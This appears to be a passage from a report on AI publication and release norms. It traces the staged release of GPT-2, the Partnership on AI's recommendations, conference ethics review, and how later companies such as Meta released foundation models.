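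OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the text from the full model, which OpenAI did not consider good enough to use alone. Arithmetic supports that judgment. If one article in a hundred were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human articles, then among 10,000 articles it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six flags would be false.

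By November other groups had released models of similar size. OpenAI wrote that it had still kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The senior employee Shevlane interviewed conceded that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final decision.

### The dinner in March

The Partnership's main recorded part in the staged release of GPT-2 was a dinner it hosted with OpenAI in early March, between the first and second releases. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley described the dinner in *When is it appropriate to publish high-stakes AI research*. The guests, who included AI researchers and corporate managers, played the review panel of an imaginary technology company deciding whether to publish a piece of research. They discussed whether real companies should check for malicious uses before publishing, and according to Shevlane they did not agree.

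OpenAI and the Partnership consulted each other only after OpenAI had made its main decision. Leibowicz and colleagues wrote that the GPT-2 decision had inspired the dinner. Crootof's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) likewise listed the Partnership's event among the effects of OpenAI's choice. Crootof, a law professor, had commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement and so was not a detached observer, but the Partnership's own account gives the same order of events.

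The Partnership is slightly more likely to have influenced the later steps. OpenAI first described its approach as a staged release in May, after the dinner, and cited "the input of stakeholders and experts" among its reasons for the second step. Guests at the dinner may have been among those experts. But there is no record that anyone there proposed releasing GPT-2 in stages by model size or sharing it under a legal agreement, and the group could hardly have recommended a schedule when it could not agree on whether to check for misuse. The evidence therefore does not show that OpenAI adopted the Partnership's advice.

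OpenAI gave the Partnership modest credit. It included the dinner in its August timeline, and in November it said it would continue the discussion through the Partnership's project on responsible publication. That project's white paper, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, made six recommendations and came out in 2021, well after the last GPT-2 release.

The dinner may have had more influence on another guest, a leader at a major industry lab. A Partnership employee told Shevlane that this guest had recently designed the lab's publication review process and left keen to look into adding a check for malicious uses. This is the kind of slow, personal influence that Dafoe expected from governance work. Shevlane did not name the lab or report whether it made any changes.

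### Copies, and labs that held back

A staged release gains time only until someone else releases an equivalent model. GPT-2 was a poor candidate for one because its methods were not new, its training data came from the public internet and, by Shevlane's estimate, the computing power to train it cost about $25,000 to $50,000.

Connor Leahy spent about 200 hours of a university vacation building a copy of GPT-2, using about $43,000 worth of computing power that Google provided free. In June Leahy announced a plan to release it. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, called the next day and explained in detail how people might misuse GPT-2. Leahy was impressed but still meant to go ahead. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making very advanced AI safe, then argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that getting researchers used to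 respecting one another's caution could matter a great deal when more powerful systems arrived. Leahy immediately dropped the plan.

Of the conversations in the episode, this one has the strongest evidence of having been decisive. Leahy had a public plan, someone intervened, and Leahy changed course for the stated reason. Neither the Partnership nor any other forum was involved. The stakes were smaller than they first seemed, because Leahy's model turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's. But in an *Addendum* about its quality, Leahy explained that someone might still use it as a shortcut to a better model, and that releasing it would undercut the argument for restraint.

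Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released their copy of GPT-2 two days after OpenAI wrote that nobody had released one. It generally scored a little worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter model. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing power from Google, mostly on experiments that did not help. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could have trained one such model for under $10,000. The two had wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access to it, so OpenAI's secrecy helped lead them to make a copy, which then undermined that secrecy.

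Google had a commercial reason to give away computing power. It was competing with the chipmaker NVIDIA and wanted researchers to write code that ran on Google's chips. According to Gokaslan, the Google team asked the students to release their model quietly because it did not want headlines about giving away dangerous computing power. Google's membership of the Partnership did not stop one part of the company from paying for copies of a model that OpenAI was trying to hold back, and the Partnership's tenets did not forbid it.

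Other developers showed restraint. Hugging Face, which then made conversational software, promised not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought people exaggerated the danger of fake news but followed OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the model. An OpenAI employee attributed this to fear of bad publicity. Facebook and Harvard researchers withheld a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

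A loose norm therefore formed among a few companies for a few months, with almost no help from a forum. OpenAI had made careless release look bad, and companies with lawyers and press officers responded. Universities have less control over what their researchers publish, and nobody oversees students working on their own. Shevlane estimated that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2, and judged the staged release a partial success.

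### Researchers object and policy experts approve

In *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recalled that many machine-learning researchers saw the February announcement as a bid for attention that harmed openness and made the work harder to check, while people in AI policy were mostly pleased. The policy people liked the attempt to develop norms while little was at stake, though they did not necessarily think GPT-2 was dangerous.

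The staged release had immediate drawbacks for researchers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that belonged to the Partnership in 2020, called on OpenAI to give academics the full model. It argued that a respected lab acting alone endangered the field's norms of open publication. Some researchers also resented that journalists had tried GPT-2 before they could. They saw the safety of a language model as a technical question that their field was best placed to answer by experiment.

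OpenAI's policy staff agreed only in part. One of them told Shevlane that AI researchers could help a great deal with detecting generated text but had no idea how someone might use it to destabilise a government in East Africa, so OpenAI needed disinformation experts for that. The point about expertise is fair, but four partner institutions were few for either kind of work. The Partnership's members might have helped to find and vet others, but there is no sign that OpenAI used the Partnership this way.

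### Grover and CTRL

Grover, a model that writes fake news articles on request, gave the researchers' case for openness its best support. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained its largest version, as big as GPT-2, for about $25,000, plus $10,000 to gather the data. They had Grover rewrite articles from propaganda websites, then asked paid raters how trustworthy 100 originals and 100 rewrites seemed, with three raters per article. The raters trusted Grover's versions more, giving them an average of 2.42 out of 3, compared with 2.19 for the originals.

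Zellers and colleagues then turned Grover into a detector. After training on 5,000 generated and 5,000 human articles, it distinguished the two with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the best other detector. They concluded that the best defence against a generator like Grover was the generator itself, and that keeping models private would leave people with little protection.

The result depended on having plenty of examples from the right source. When the detector was trained on very few articles from the generator it was meant to identify, its accuracy stayed near 50 percent, no better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller version of Grover raised this to about 78 percent. Zellers accepted Shevlane's point that even a good detector protects no one until websites install it and readers care about the answer. The experiment makes a strong case for giving models to researchers,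 but a weaker one for giving them to everybody.

The team took roughly that approach with its own release. It published smaller generators, detectors of every size and the training code, which OpenAI had withheld. It did not post the largest generator online but sent it to researchers who asked by email, after checking little more than a web search for their names. Zellers thought public release would have been safe but did not want to antagonise colleagues who disagreed. The team hadn't contacted OpenAI beforehand. In September, when other large models were available, it released the largest Grover too.

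Salesforce, a business software company that had joined the Partnership in 2017, did ask it for help. In September, Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users specify the style and subject of the text. In the accompanying paper, *CTRL* (2019), the Salesforce researchers argued that scientists had a poor record of restraining themselves with voluntary moratoriums. They had therefore asked experts at the Partnership, who they said drew on values from across society, to review the model before its release. They had also considered how people might misuse the model, and they attached a code of conduct that they acknowledged had no legal force.

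Shevlane's interviews show a much narrower process. Salesforce spoke to the Partnership's employees, who signed confidentiality agreements. The member organisations, including the civil society groups that might have represented a wider public, took no part because the Partnership had no procedure for involving them. The Partnership's staff gave Salesforce a list of questions they were developing, including why the researchers might regret the publication a year later and how their work might have changed society in twenty years. Salesforce answered the questions privately with its ethics team and sent back a summary of its conclusions. It later refused to show Shevlane the answers.

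The Partnership's employees did not recommend releasing CTRL, and did not think it was their place to recommend anything. When they read a draft of the paper, they worried that readers would think the member organisations had been involved, and asked Salesforce to make clear that only the Partnership's staff had been.

Unlike OpenAI, Salesforce consulted the Partnership before its decision to release its model, CTRL. It adopted the Partnership's questions as part of its review and posted them alongside the model. The Partnership therefore had more influence over CTRL than over GPT-2, but that influence was over procedure. Nobody has produced evidence that Salesforce planned to do anything other than release CTRL, or that the questions changed its plans. The consultation clearly gave Salesforce an argument that its release was responsible, two months before OpenAI completed the release of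 GPT-2.

### GPT-3 stays behind an interface

OpenAI took a different approach with its next large language model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. It described the model in a paper in May 2020 and the following month offered access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send text to a model and receive text back. Developers of many later frontier models also relied on this arrangement, known as structured access. OpenAI could monitor requests, vet companies that wanted to build products, and cut off anyone who broke its rules. Academics could study the model without OpenAI having to trust them with a copy.

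Scale made this possible, because training GPT-3 took more than 100 times as much computing power as training GPT-2, along with engineers who could make thousands of chips work together efficiently. By February 2022, around two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, Shevlane knew of no open copy. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that a person could by then train a GPT-2-class model for about $20.

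OpenAI used staged release again for CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with descriptions. Between steps, it learned that people were using CLIP to guide image generators, a use it had not given much thought. For its main language models, though, OpenAI replaced the gradual release of open weights with access through the interface.

Safety was one reason for the interface, which an OpenAI employee described to Shevlane as a way of following up on "unfinished business from GPT-2". The senior employee recalled that OpenAI had delayed the GPT-3 paper for months and deliberately made it dull, to avoid speeding up a race towards more powerful AI.

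Money was another factor. The same employee said that the interface began around January 2020 as an internal tool, so more staff could experiment with GPT-3. People then realised that it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and a product would show Microsoft that OpenAI could earn revenue. The paper had been published quietly, but after the launch, early customers' demonstrations made GPT-3 famous within weeks.

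The two motives are hard to separate because OpenAI could neither charge for the model nor monitor its use if anyone could download it. Shevlane allowed that the interface might be mainly a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus. Vetting customers and forbidding some uses probably reduced OpenAI's sales, so safety, or at least concern for its reputation, seems to have shaped the rules. The commercial motive better explains why OpenAI offered customers such a powerful model at all, and the timing.

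It also helps explain why this restriction lasted longer than the one on GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI drew mostly criticism for withholding GPT-2, while Google gained from helping others copy it. With GPT-3, OpenAI had a product to protect, so it no longer needed rival labs or a forum to make withholding the model worthwhile.

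## Who adopted the Partnership's advice on publishing AI research?

The Partnership on AI published the white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* on 6 May 2021, eighteen months after OpenAI released the last GPT-2 model. The paper makes six recommendations on how to publish research that other people might misuse. The Partnership's staff had spent about two years meeting with researchers and studying how biologists and computer security specialists handle dangerous results.

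Some of the researchers they met thought the consequences of their work were outside their remit. Others felt responsible but didn't know what to do. Many wanted AI to turn out well but disagreed strongly about how to weigh open science against possible harm.

Employees of OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Facebook and Microsoft gave feedback on the ideas, but the Partnership warned that the paper did not represent the views of any particular member.

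### The six recommendations

| Audience | Recommendation | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1. Disclose more in papers | State the contribution and motivation, the possible consequences and the computing power used |
| Individual researchers | 2. Make it normal to discuss consequences | Hold seminars, work with other disciplines, ask colleagues and managers what they foresee |
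| Research leaders | 3. Review consequences earlier | Raise them while a project is still an idea, when changing it is easy |
| Research leaders | 4. Commend people who identify risks | Support researchers who might otherwise fear for their funding, publications or reputation |
| Conferences and journals | 5. Widen peer review | Judge how thoroughly authors have considered the consequences |
| Conferences and journals | 6. Review risk separately | Have experts from several fields decide whether a risky paper needs cuts, a staged release or restricted code |

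The Partnership wanted authors to discuss risks in proportion to the size of their advance. An author with a small improvement could cite an earlier discussion, while an author with a breakthrough should write a new one. For example, every paper that improves facial recognition carries some risk of aiding surveillance, but repeating that warning in a hundred papers would help nobody.

The last two recommendations are separate because authors would disclose fewer risks if conferences rejected papers over the risks they disclosed. Ordinary reviewers would therefore reward thorough disclosure, and a different group would decide whether publication was safe, without relying only on the author's own list of risks.

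The Partnership did not settle which research is risky enough for special treatment. It suggested risk levels like those for biological laboratories but left them to future work, so two labs could follow the advice and still treat the same result differently.

The Partnership also left product releases mostly to later work, although it acknowledged that the line between publishing research and deploying a product is often unclear at AI companies. OpenAI was already offering access to GPT-3, so many of the decisions a leading developer had to make fell outside the recommendations.

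### Timing a release, and a pool of experts

On a web page about the project, the Partnership on AI had also sorted out the ways in which researchers could time a release:

- Delayed release: they wait until they are satisfied that safeguards are in place.
- Staged release: they proceed in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
- Evented release: they wait for an outside event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work.
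- Timed release: they announce a date in advance, which gives others time to prepare.
- Periodic evaluation: they announce a date on which they will reconsider releasing more, without promising to do so.

A timed release is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether the date has passed. A delayed release is harder to check, because the researchers judge their own safeguards. An evented release can make a race worse. If two labs each plan to publish once the other gets close, a rumour of progress at one may be enough to make both publish.

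Researchers who wait to publish may lose credit for a discovery. The Partnership suggested two practical ways to reduce that risk. Researchers could publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code that reveals nothing about its contents but later lets them prove they had already written it. They could also keep a log of papers that a journal had accepted but not yet published, and show it to employers.

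The Partnership's advice is less helpful to a cautious company that fears a competitor will launch first. The Partnership acknowledged this problem and offered to coordinate discussions and experiments, but none of its release options would stop the competitor from launching first.

The Partnership suggested creating a pool of experts to advise on difficult cases. It might include security specialists, social scientists, ethicists, people from affected communities and even science fiction writers, who are practised at imagining how technology goes wrong. A body such as the Partnership would choose a few of them for each case. They would sign non-disclosure agreements so that a company could show them unpublished work without worrying that a competitor would learn of it. Companies that took the advice might receive a certificate.

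The Partnership does not appear to have created the pool. Its project page still described the pool as a possibility in September 2026. The 2021 white paper listed a database of expert reviewers as further work and noted that reviewers usually receive no direct pay. The closest the Partnership came to a trial was its confidential review of Salesforce's CTRL model in 2019, which involved only its own staff.

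### NeurIPS moved first

The fifth recommendation resembles a rule that a leading machine-learning conference, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), introduced for its 2020 meeting, a year before the white paper. Each paper had to include a "broader impact statement" covering the work's possible benefits and harms to society. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021), the rule mirrored a 2018 proposal by the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues. The Partnership cited the NeurIPS rule as an existing experiment, so here the conference influenced the Partnership.

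The Partnership had some part in NeurIPS's next change to the rule. It described a workshop on the broader impacts of AI research at the 2020 conference as its own, and Rosie Campbell, who led the work on the white paper, helped organise it. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) reports that the organisers of the 2021 conference considered views from that workshop when they reviewed the rule, along with a survey of authors, the experience of other fields and wider discussions. They then replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist because authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, though nothing shows that the workshop changed the outcome.

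Ashurst, another of the workshop's organisers, and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words. Authors in effect opted out for around 10 percent of papers, which the rules allowed for work with no foreseeable application. They did so for 25 percent of theory papers and 2 percent of applied ones. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, though Ashurst and colleagues called this a crude measure.

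The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions. This was probably the most serious response to the rule, but OpenAI had begun offering access to GPT-3 six months before the conference met, so readers of the statement were learning about a release that was already under way.

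Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. Efficiency came up in 30 percent, bias in 24 percent and privacy in 19 percent, while effects on jobs and on the media, including fake news, each came up in about 6 percent. Some authors listed only benefits, and others declared that their work could harm nobody. Nanayakkara and colleagues also cited a small survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on the statement and tended to see it as a burden.

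NeurIPS also had a version of the sixth recommendation in place in 2020. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the conference sent flagged papers to ethics advisers if their technical reviews were strong. The advisers received 13 papers, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021). The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. This process had more force than the statements because it could lead to a paper's rejection.

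### What became of the requirement

Other conferences also took up the practice that the Partnership recommended, but they modeled it on NeurIPS. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) gives the example of a major computer vision conference, which adapted the NeurIPS ethics guidelines in 2022 and strongly encouraged authors to discuss the consequences of their work.

The checklist worked best where its questions were concrete. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examined NeurIPS papers that used crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks such as labelling images. In 2020, 12 percent of these papers disclosed payments and 18 percent discussed review by an ethics board. The 2021 checklist included questions about both. Pay disclosure then rose sharply, but mentions of ethics boards did not rise significantly.

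Questions about consequences for society are easier to dismiss. The checklist still asks whether a paper discusses both benefits and harms, but authors may answer no. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers no and explains that it mentions benefits but no harms. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) includes the complaint that the long NeurIPS checklist leads researchers to think of ethics as bureaucracy. The Partnership had warned in 2021 that badly designed rules could feel like "box-ticking exercises".

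The best evidence on whether ethics review changes research comes from another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which makes rejected papers public. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds. They traced 446 flagged papers that ICLR rejected or the authors withdrew, and that later appeared elsewhere.

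| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly a change of wording | 153 | 34% |
| Change to methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. One author told Nishi and colleagues that peer review was really "an editorial process". The count may understate the effect because it excludes projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, but some of the 76 papers may have changed for unrelated reasons.

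Nishi and colleagues recommended ethics review before researchers collect data and run experiments. The Partnership had given research leaders much the same advice five years earlier. Nishi and colleagues also proposed that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper, so that reviewers still learn of the concern after a rejection.

### Companies and Stanford write their own rules

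By 2022 the leading developers released their models in very different ways. Meta and the volunteer group EleutherAI favoured open release, OpenAI sold access through an interface, and Google and DeepMind published only papers about their largest models. A year after the Partnership's white paper, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University wrote in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022) that the field "currently lacks norms on release". They thought it was a problem that each developer set its policy alone, because one careless release could harm everyone and each company was wasting effort rediscovering the same dangers.

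They proposed a review board to handle outside researchers' requests for access to a model:

1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it would like to see.
2. A researcher sends a proposal of two or three pages, with a plan for managing risks.
3. At least three board members review it, including one from the developer.
4. The board recommends approval, rejection or delay.
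5. The developer makes the final decision.

Norms would then have built up from individual cases, much as case law does. The developer could have overruled the board, but everyone would have known. The Partnership's recommendations did not make such deviations visible. However, the board would have dealt only with access for research, so a company could have cooperated fully with it and still launched a product whenever it liked.

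Sixteen days later, on 2 June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, issued their own joint principles in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). The companies recommended that providers publish and enforce rules against misuse, test their models and document the weaknesses, seek a wide range of views, and share what they learn. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft provided supportive quotes.

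The Partnership had encouraged companies to work together on deployment practices, so the principles could count as a response to its advice. However, the companies did not mention the Partnership and wrote that they had drawn on their own experience of offering models through an interface. They were largely recommending what they already did. Their examples of enforcement, such as limits on how fast customers can use a model, suited their businesses. The principles set no minimum testing period and no conditions for holding a model back, so no company had to give up a launch.

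Percy Liang, lead author of the Stanford proposal and one of the organisers who introduced the NeurIPS checklist, praised the principles as a first step. But he added that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result, and that academia and civil society should have more of a voice, which the Partnership had been set up to give them.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) credited the Partnership and Stanford with making room for discussion, but found "no standards body or default convener" for decisions about release more than six years after the Partnership was founded. Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's 2019 report on the release of GPT-2 and had since moved to Hugging Face, suggested that a new, independent body might help. Solaiman also warned that companies could use such efforts to argue for regulating themselves without outside accountability.

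### Why companies publish less

Solaiman also charted how developers released well-known generative models between 2018 and 2022. Openness was common until GPT-2. After that, large companies increasingly closed their most powerful models, while smaller groups founded on a belief in openness kept releasing theirs. Google and DeepMind had the most closed systems, and OpenAI restricted access more often than it refused it.

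Solaiman listed competition, intellectual property and the danger of misuse as reasons to hold back training code and technical descriptions, which help others build a copy of a model. OpenAI cited both competition and safety in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, its most important model. The report left out the model's size, how OpenAI had assembled the training data and how much computing power it had used. Leaving out the computing power went against the first recommendation of the Partnership, of which OpenAI was a member. The Partnership had asked researchers to report that figure partly because it helps others judge who could build something similar.

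The safety argument for secrecy is strongest for material that helps someone copy a model. It is weaker for test results and descriptions of the training data, which outsiders need to judge the risks. Solaiman gave intellectual property, consent and privacy, not misuse, as the reasons for withholding test results and data descriptions. The Partnership had foreseen that a company might claim to be acting responsibly when it restricted publication mainly to protect its intellectual property, and conceded in its white paper that outsiders would find the two motives hard to tell apart. A company that publishes less is therefore not necessarily following the Partnership's advice, even if it cites safety.

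### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

At the end of 2026, two leading companies faced the kind of decision the publication-norms project was about. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

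Anthropic and OpenAI held back almost everything else. They named no algorithm and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). They also restricted access to the research, Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

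The companies told the US government first, and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December from three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency. The three bodies jointly said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the agency described a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that conflicting warnings had rattled markets that week, and that the government and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm fears.

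These accounts do not mention any role for the Partnership or the Frontier Model Forum. Both companies belong to the Forum and may have talked there in private, but the outside party they said they consulted was the government.

Their approach resembles coordinated disclosure, the way computer security researchers handle software flaws. The Partnership had examined this practice and explained why it was hard to apply to AI. If a new model can make convincing fake videos, there is no obvious person to warn. A flaw in cryptography is easier to handle, since government agencies and standards bodies can tell people to change systems.

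Anthropic had already followed this practice in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its researchers found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic sent advance copies to the government, industry partners and the designers of the affected scheme, then published the attacks in full. Neither attack threatened any system in use. In December, when the weaknesses affected cryptography in use, Anthropic and OpenAI kept the methods secret.

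Matching secrecy to danger in this way is close to what the Partnership had recommended, but the companies did not need a forum to arrive at it. They could call a government agency, and they had a strong interest in not being blamed for an attack. The main difference is that the Partnership's pool of experts would have included independent specialists and people from affected communities, and neither group had any announced role in deciding what the public would learn.

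## Did companies follow the Partnership's guidance on releasing foundation models?

The Partnership on AI's 2021 advice on publishing research left most product releases to later guidance. The Partnership addressed them in its Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment, launched in London on 24 October 2023, about a week before the first global summit on AI safety. A foundation model is a large model, trained on vast amounts of data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples.

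The Partnership's steering committee on safety-critical AI began discussing the subject in 2022, and drafting started with a workshop in April 2023. The Partnership's project page, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, lists fifteen people in the working group. Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each had one employee in it, and no Chinese developer took part. Five other members came from research institutes and non-profits, and two from the Partnership itself.

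Most of the leading Western developers therefore contributed to the guidance. But the Partnership warned readers not to take it as the view of any contributor or their employer, so these companies had not promised to follow it.

### Three types of model, four types of release

A developer using the guidance picks a type of model and a type of release. A specialised model does a narrow task, such as generating music. Advanced models include chatbots, image generators and code generators. The Partnership defines frontier models as those that "significantly advance capabilities" beyond the current state of the art. The developer may release the weights openly, offer access only through an interface, keep the model inside the company, or release a limited version to demonstrate research.

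The Partnership's website then shows the advice for that combination, drawn from 22 guidelines. Each guideline suggests a minimum set of baseline practices, and most add further practices for developers willing to do more. The table covers six of the twelve combinations.

| Model | Release | What the Partnership asks |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | Open weights | Ten guidelines, including internal safety tests and a public list of the model's "key ingredients", but no testing by outsiders |
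| Advanced | Research version | Ten guidelines, including attempts to defeat the model's own safeguards |
| Advanced | Open weights | Since 2024, a checklist that divides the work among the developer, those who adapt the model, sites that host it and makers of applications |
| Frontier | Restricted access | All 22 guidelines, including a testing plan before development starts, outside evaluation, and criteria for withdrawing the model |
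| Frontier | Inside the company | Since 2024, a checklist for models that a company builds into its own products |
| Frontier | Open weights | No list of guidelines, only advice to start with restricted access |

The fullest checklist in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) is for frontier models with restricted access, and it covers many of the choices that AI safety strategists had worried about. Its minimum practices include trying a model in limited, experimental settings before full release and changing the release plan if tests reveal risks. Under the checklist, developers should also give outside evaluators enough access, computing power and time to examine the model before launch.

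As with its tenets, the Partnership did not say how much testing is enough. It also lets developers withhold details from the key ingredient list if they think sharing them would be too dangerous. The list can include computing power and the number of parameters, which OpenAI had left out of its GPT-4 report seven months earlier.

### A frontier model with open weights

Suppose a company has trained a model that clearly outperforms all others, and it wants to let anyone download the weights. It first has to decide whether the model counts as frontier. The Partnership's website offers four questions:

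- Is the model significantly more capable than the state of the art?
- Does it use far more parameters or computing power than current models?
- Does it show an ability to teach itself that exceeds that of current AI?
- Can it execute commands or act directly in the world through the developer's products?

The model doesn't have to meet all four criteria, and a company in doubt should choose the more capable category. This company chooses "frontier" and then "open access". It gets two short paragraphs instead of a list of guidelines. The Partnership recommends that developers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they are confident they can manage the risks. Open access may become viable later, once practices have matured, if developers can demonstrate adequate safeguards.

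Under the Partnership's guidance, the company would offer the model through an interface and watch how people used it before considering whether to release the weights. This is sensible advice because releasing the weights cannot be undone. However, the Partnership left the company to decide how long the restricted stage should last, what evidence would justify ending it, and who should judge that evidence.

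People interpreted the guidance differently. *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes it as recommending against openly releasing the most capable models. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president for AI research at Meta and vice-chair of the Partnership's board, praised it as one of the most comprehensive frameworks for building and deploying models "through an open approach".

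Both readings were possible because the Partnership set a high bar for "frontier" models. It listed GPT-4, Claude, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama as examples of advanced models, and its only example of a frontier model was "extremely large multimodal models". The most capable systems of 2023 therefore fell into the middle category. A company could openly release the weights of a model as capable as its best rival's and still say that the advice on frontier models did not apply.

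### What the Partnership revised

When it launched the guidance, Partnership on AI (2023) expected to publish an updated version in spring 2024. Instead, it addressed open models again in several separate documents.

In a submission to the US government that year, Partnership on AI (2024) repeated its advice on frontier models. It also argued that the government should single out open models for restriction only if they posed a higher risk than closed ones, or a risk that closed ones did not. That is a reasonable test, but it shifts the burden of proof to the government, which would need evidence of extra risk before restricting an open model. The Partnership had originally advised developers to show that their safeguards worked before opening a frontier model.

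In April the Partnership held a workshop on open models with GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the resulting July report, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) again quoted the advice to begin with restricted access, but presented staged release as something developers "could" do. They wrote that experts were still debating which models needed staged release, and acknowledged that nobody had yet said what level of risk would weigh against releasing weights.

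European lawmakers had already set a numerical threshold for a related purpose. The Stanford institute reported in December 2023 that the EU's AI Act appeared to exempt open models trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, and the Partnership had deliberately avoided relying on it alone. But an outsider can tell whether a model is above or below such a threshold, and the Partnership offered nothing as easy to check.

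In November 2024 the Partnership published checklists for three combinations of model and release, but none covered frontier models with open weights, so the central recommendation stayed as it was in 2023. As of August 2026, the newest entry in *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, the Partnership's list of work on the guidance, was from November 2024.

### Meta's Llama models

Meta co-founded the Partnership as Facebook and was the most prominent Western developer of open-weight models. It released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, before the guidance existed. Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, is therefore the best test of whether Meta followed it.

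Meta released that model on 23 July 2024, twelve days after the Partnership's report on open models. Meta's announcement, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), called it the first "frontier-level" open source AI model. Meta had worked with outside experts to test whether the model would help people with low or moderate skills plan a chemical or biological attack, compared with using the internet alone. It had also tested whether the model would help with cyberattacks, and it found no meaningful improvement in either case.

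Meta's announcement of Llama 3.1 describes no earlier period in which the public could use the model only through an interface. If Llama 3.1 was a frontier model, as Meta's label suggests, Meta skipped this stage, which the Partnership had recommended. Meta said it was developing best practices with the Partnership and the Frontier Model Forum, but it did not cite the Partnership's deployment guidance.

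Meta could reasonably reply that the Partnership itself had classed Llama as an advanced model. Meta followed the advice for advanced open models fairly well. It tested the model, brought in outside experts, documented its work and gave developers tools for filtering dangerous text. But the Partnership's report used one of those tools, Llama Guard, as an example of good practice, so on this point the Partnership was describing what Meta already did.

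The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, found no evidence that Meta had checked whether Llama 3.1 could assist with biological weapons once its safeguards were removed. *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1*, which the group published, called this "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". This was an important weakness because anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so a developer needs to know what the model can do without them. Srikumar and colleagues had suggested that developers deliberately train a model to behave badly before they release it.

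### Meta changes course

In 2024 Meta wanted open access to become the industry standard. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open sourced. In April 2026 Meta announced the first of a new family of models in *Introducing Muse Spark*. When it released version 1.3 that September, it would not say whether it would make the weights public, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

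By then Meta had released the weights of a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer. It has 30 billion parameters and can run on a home computer, according to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026). On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, as reported in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026).

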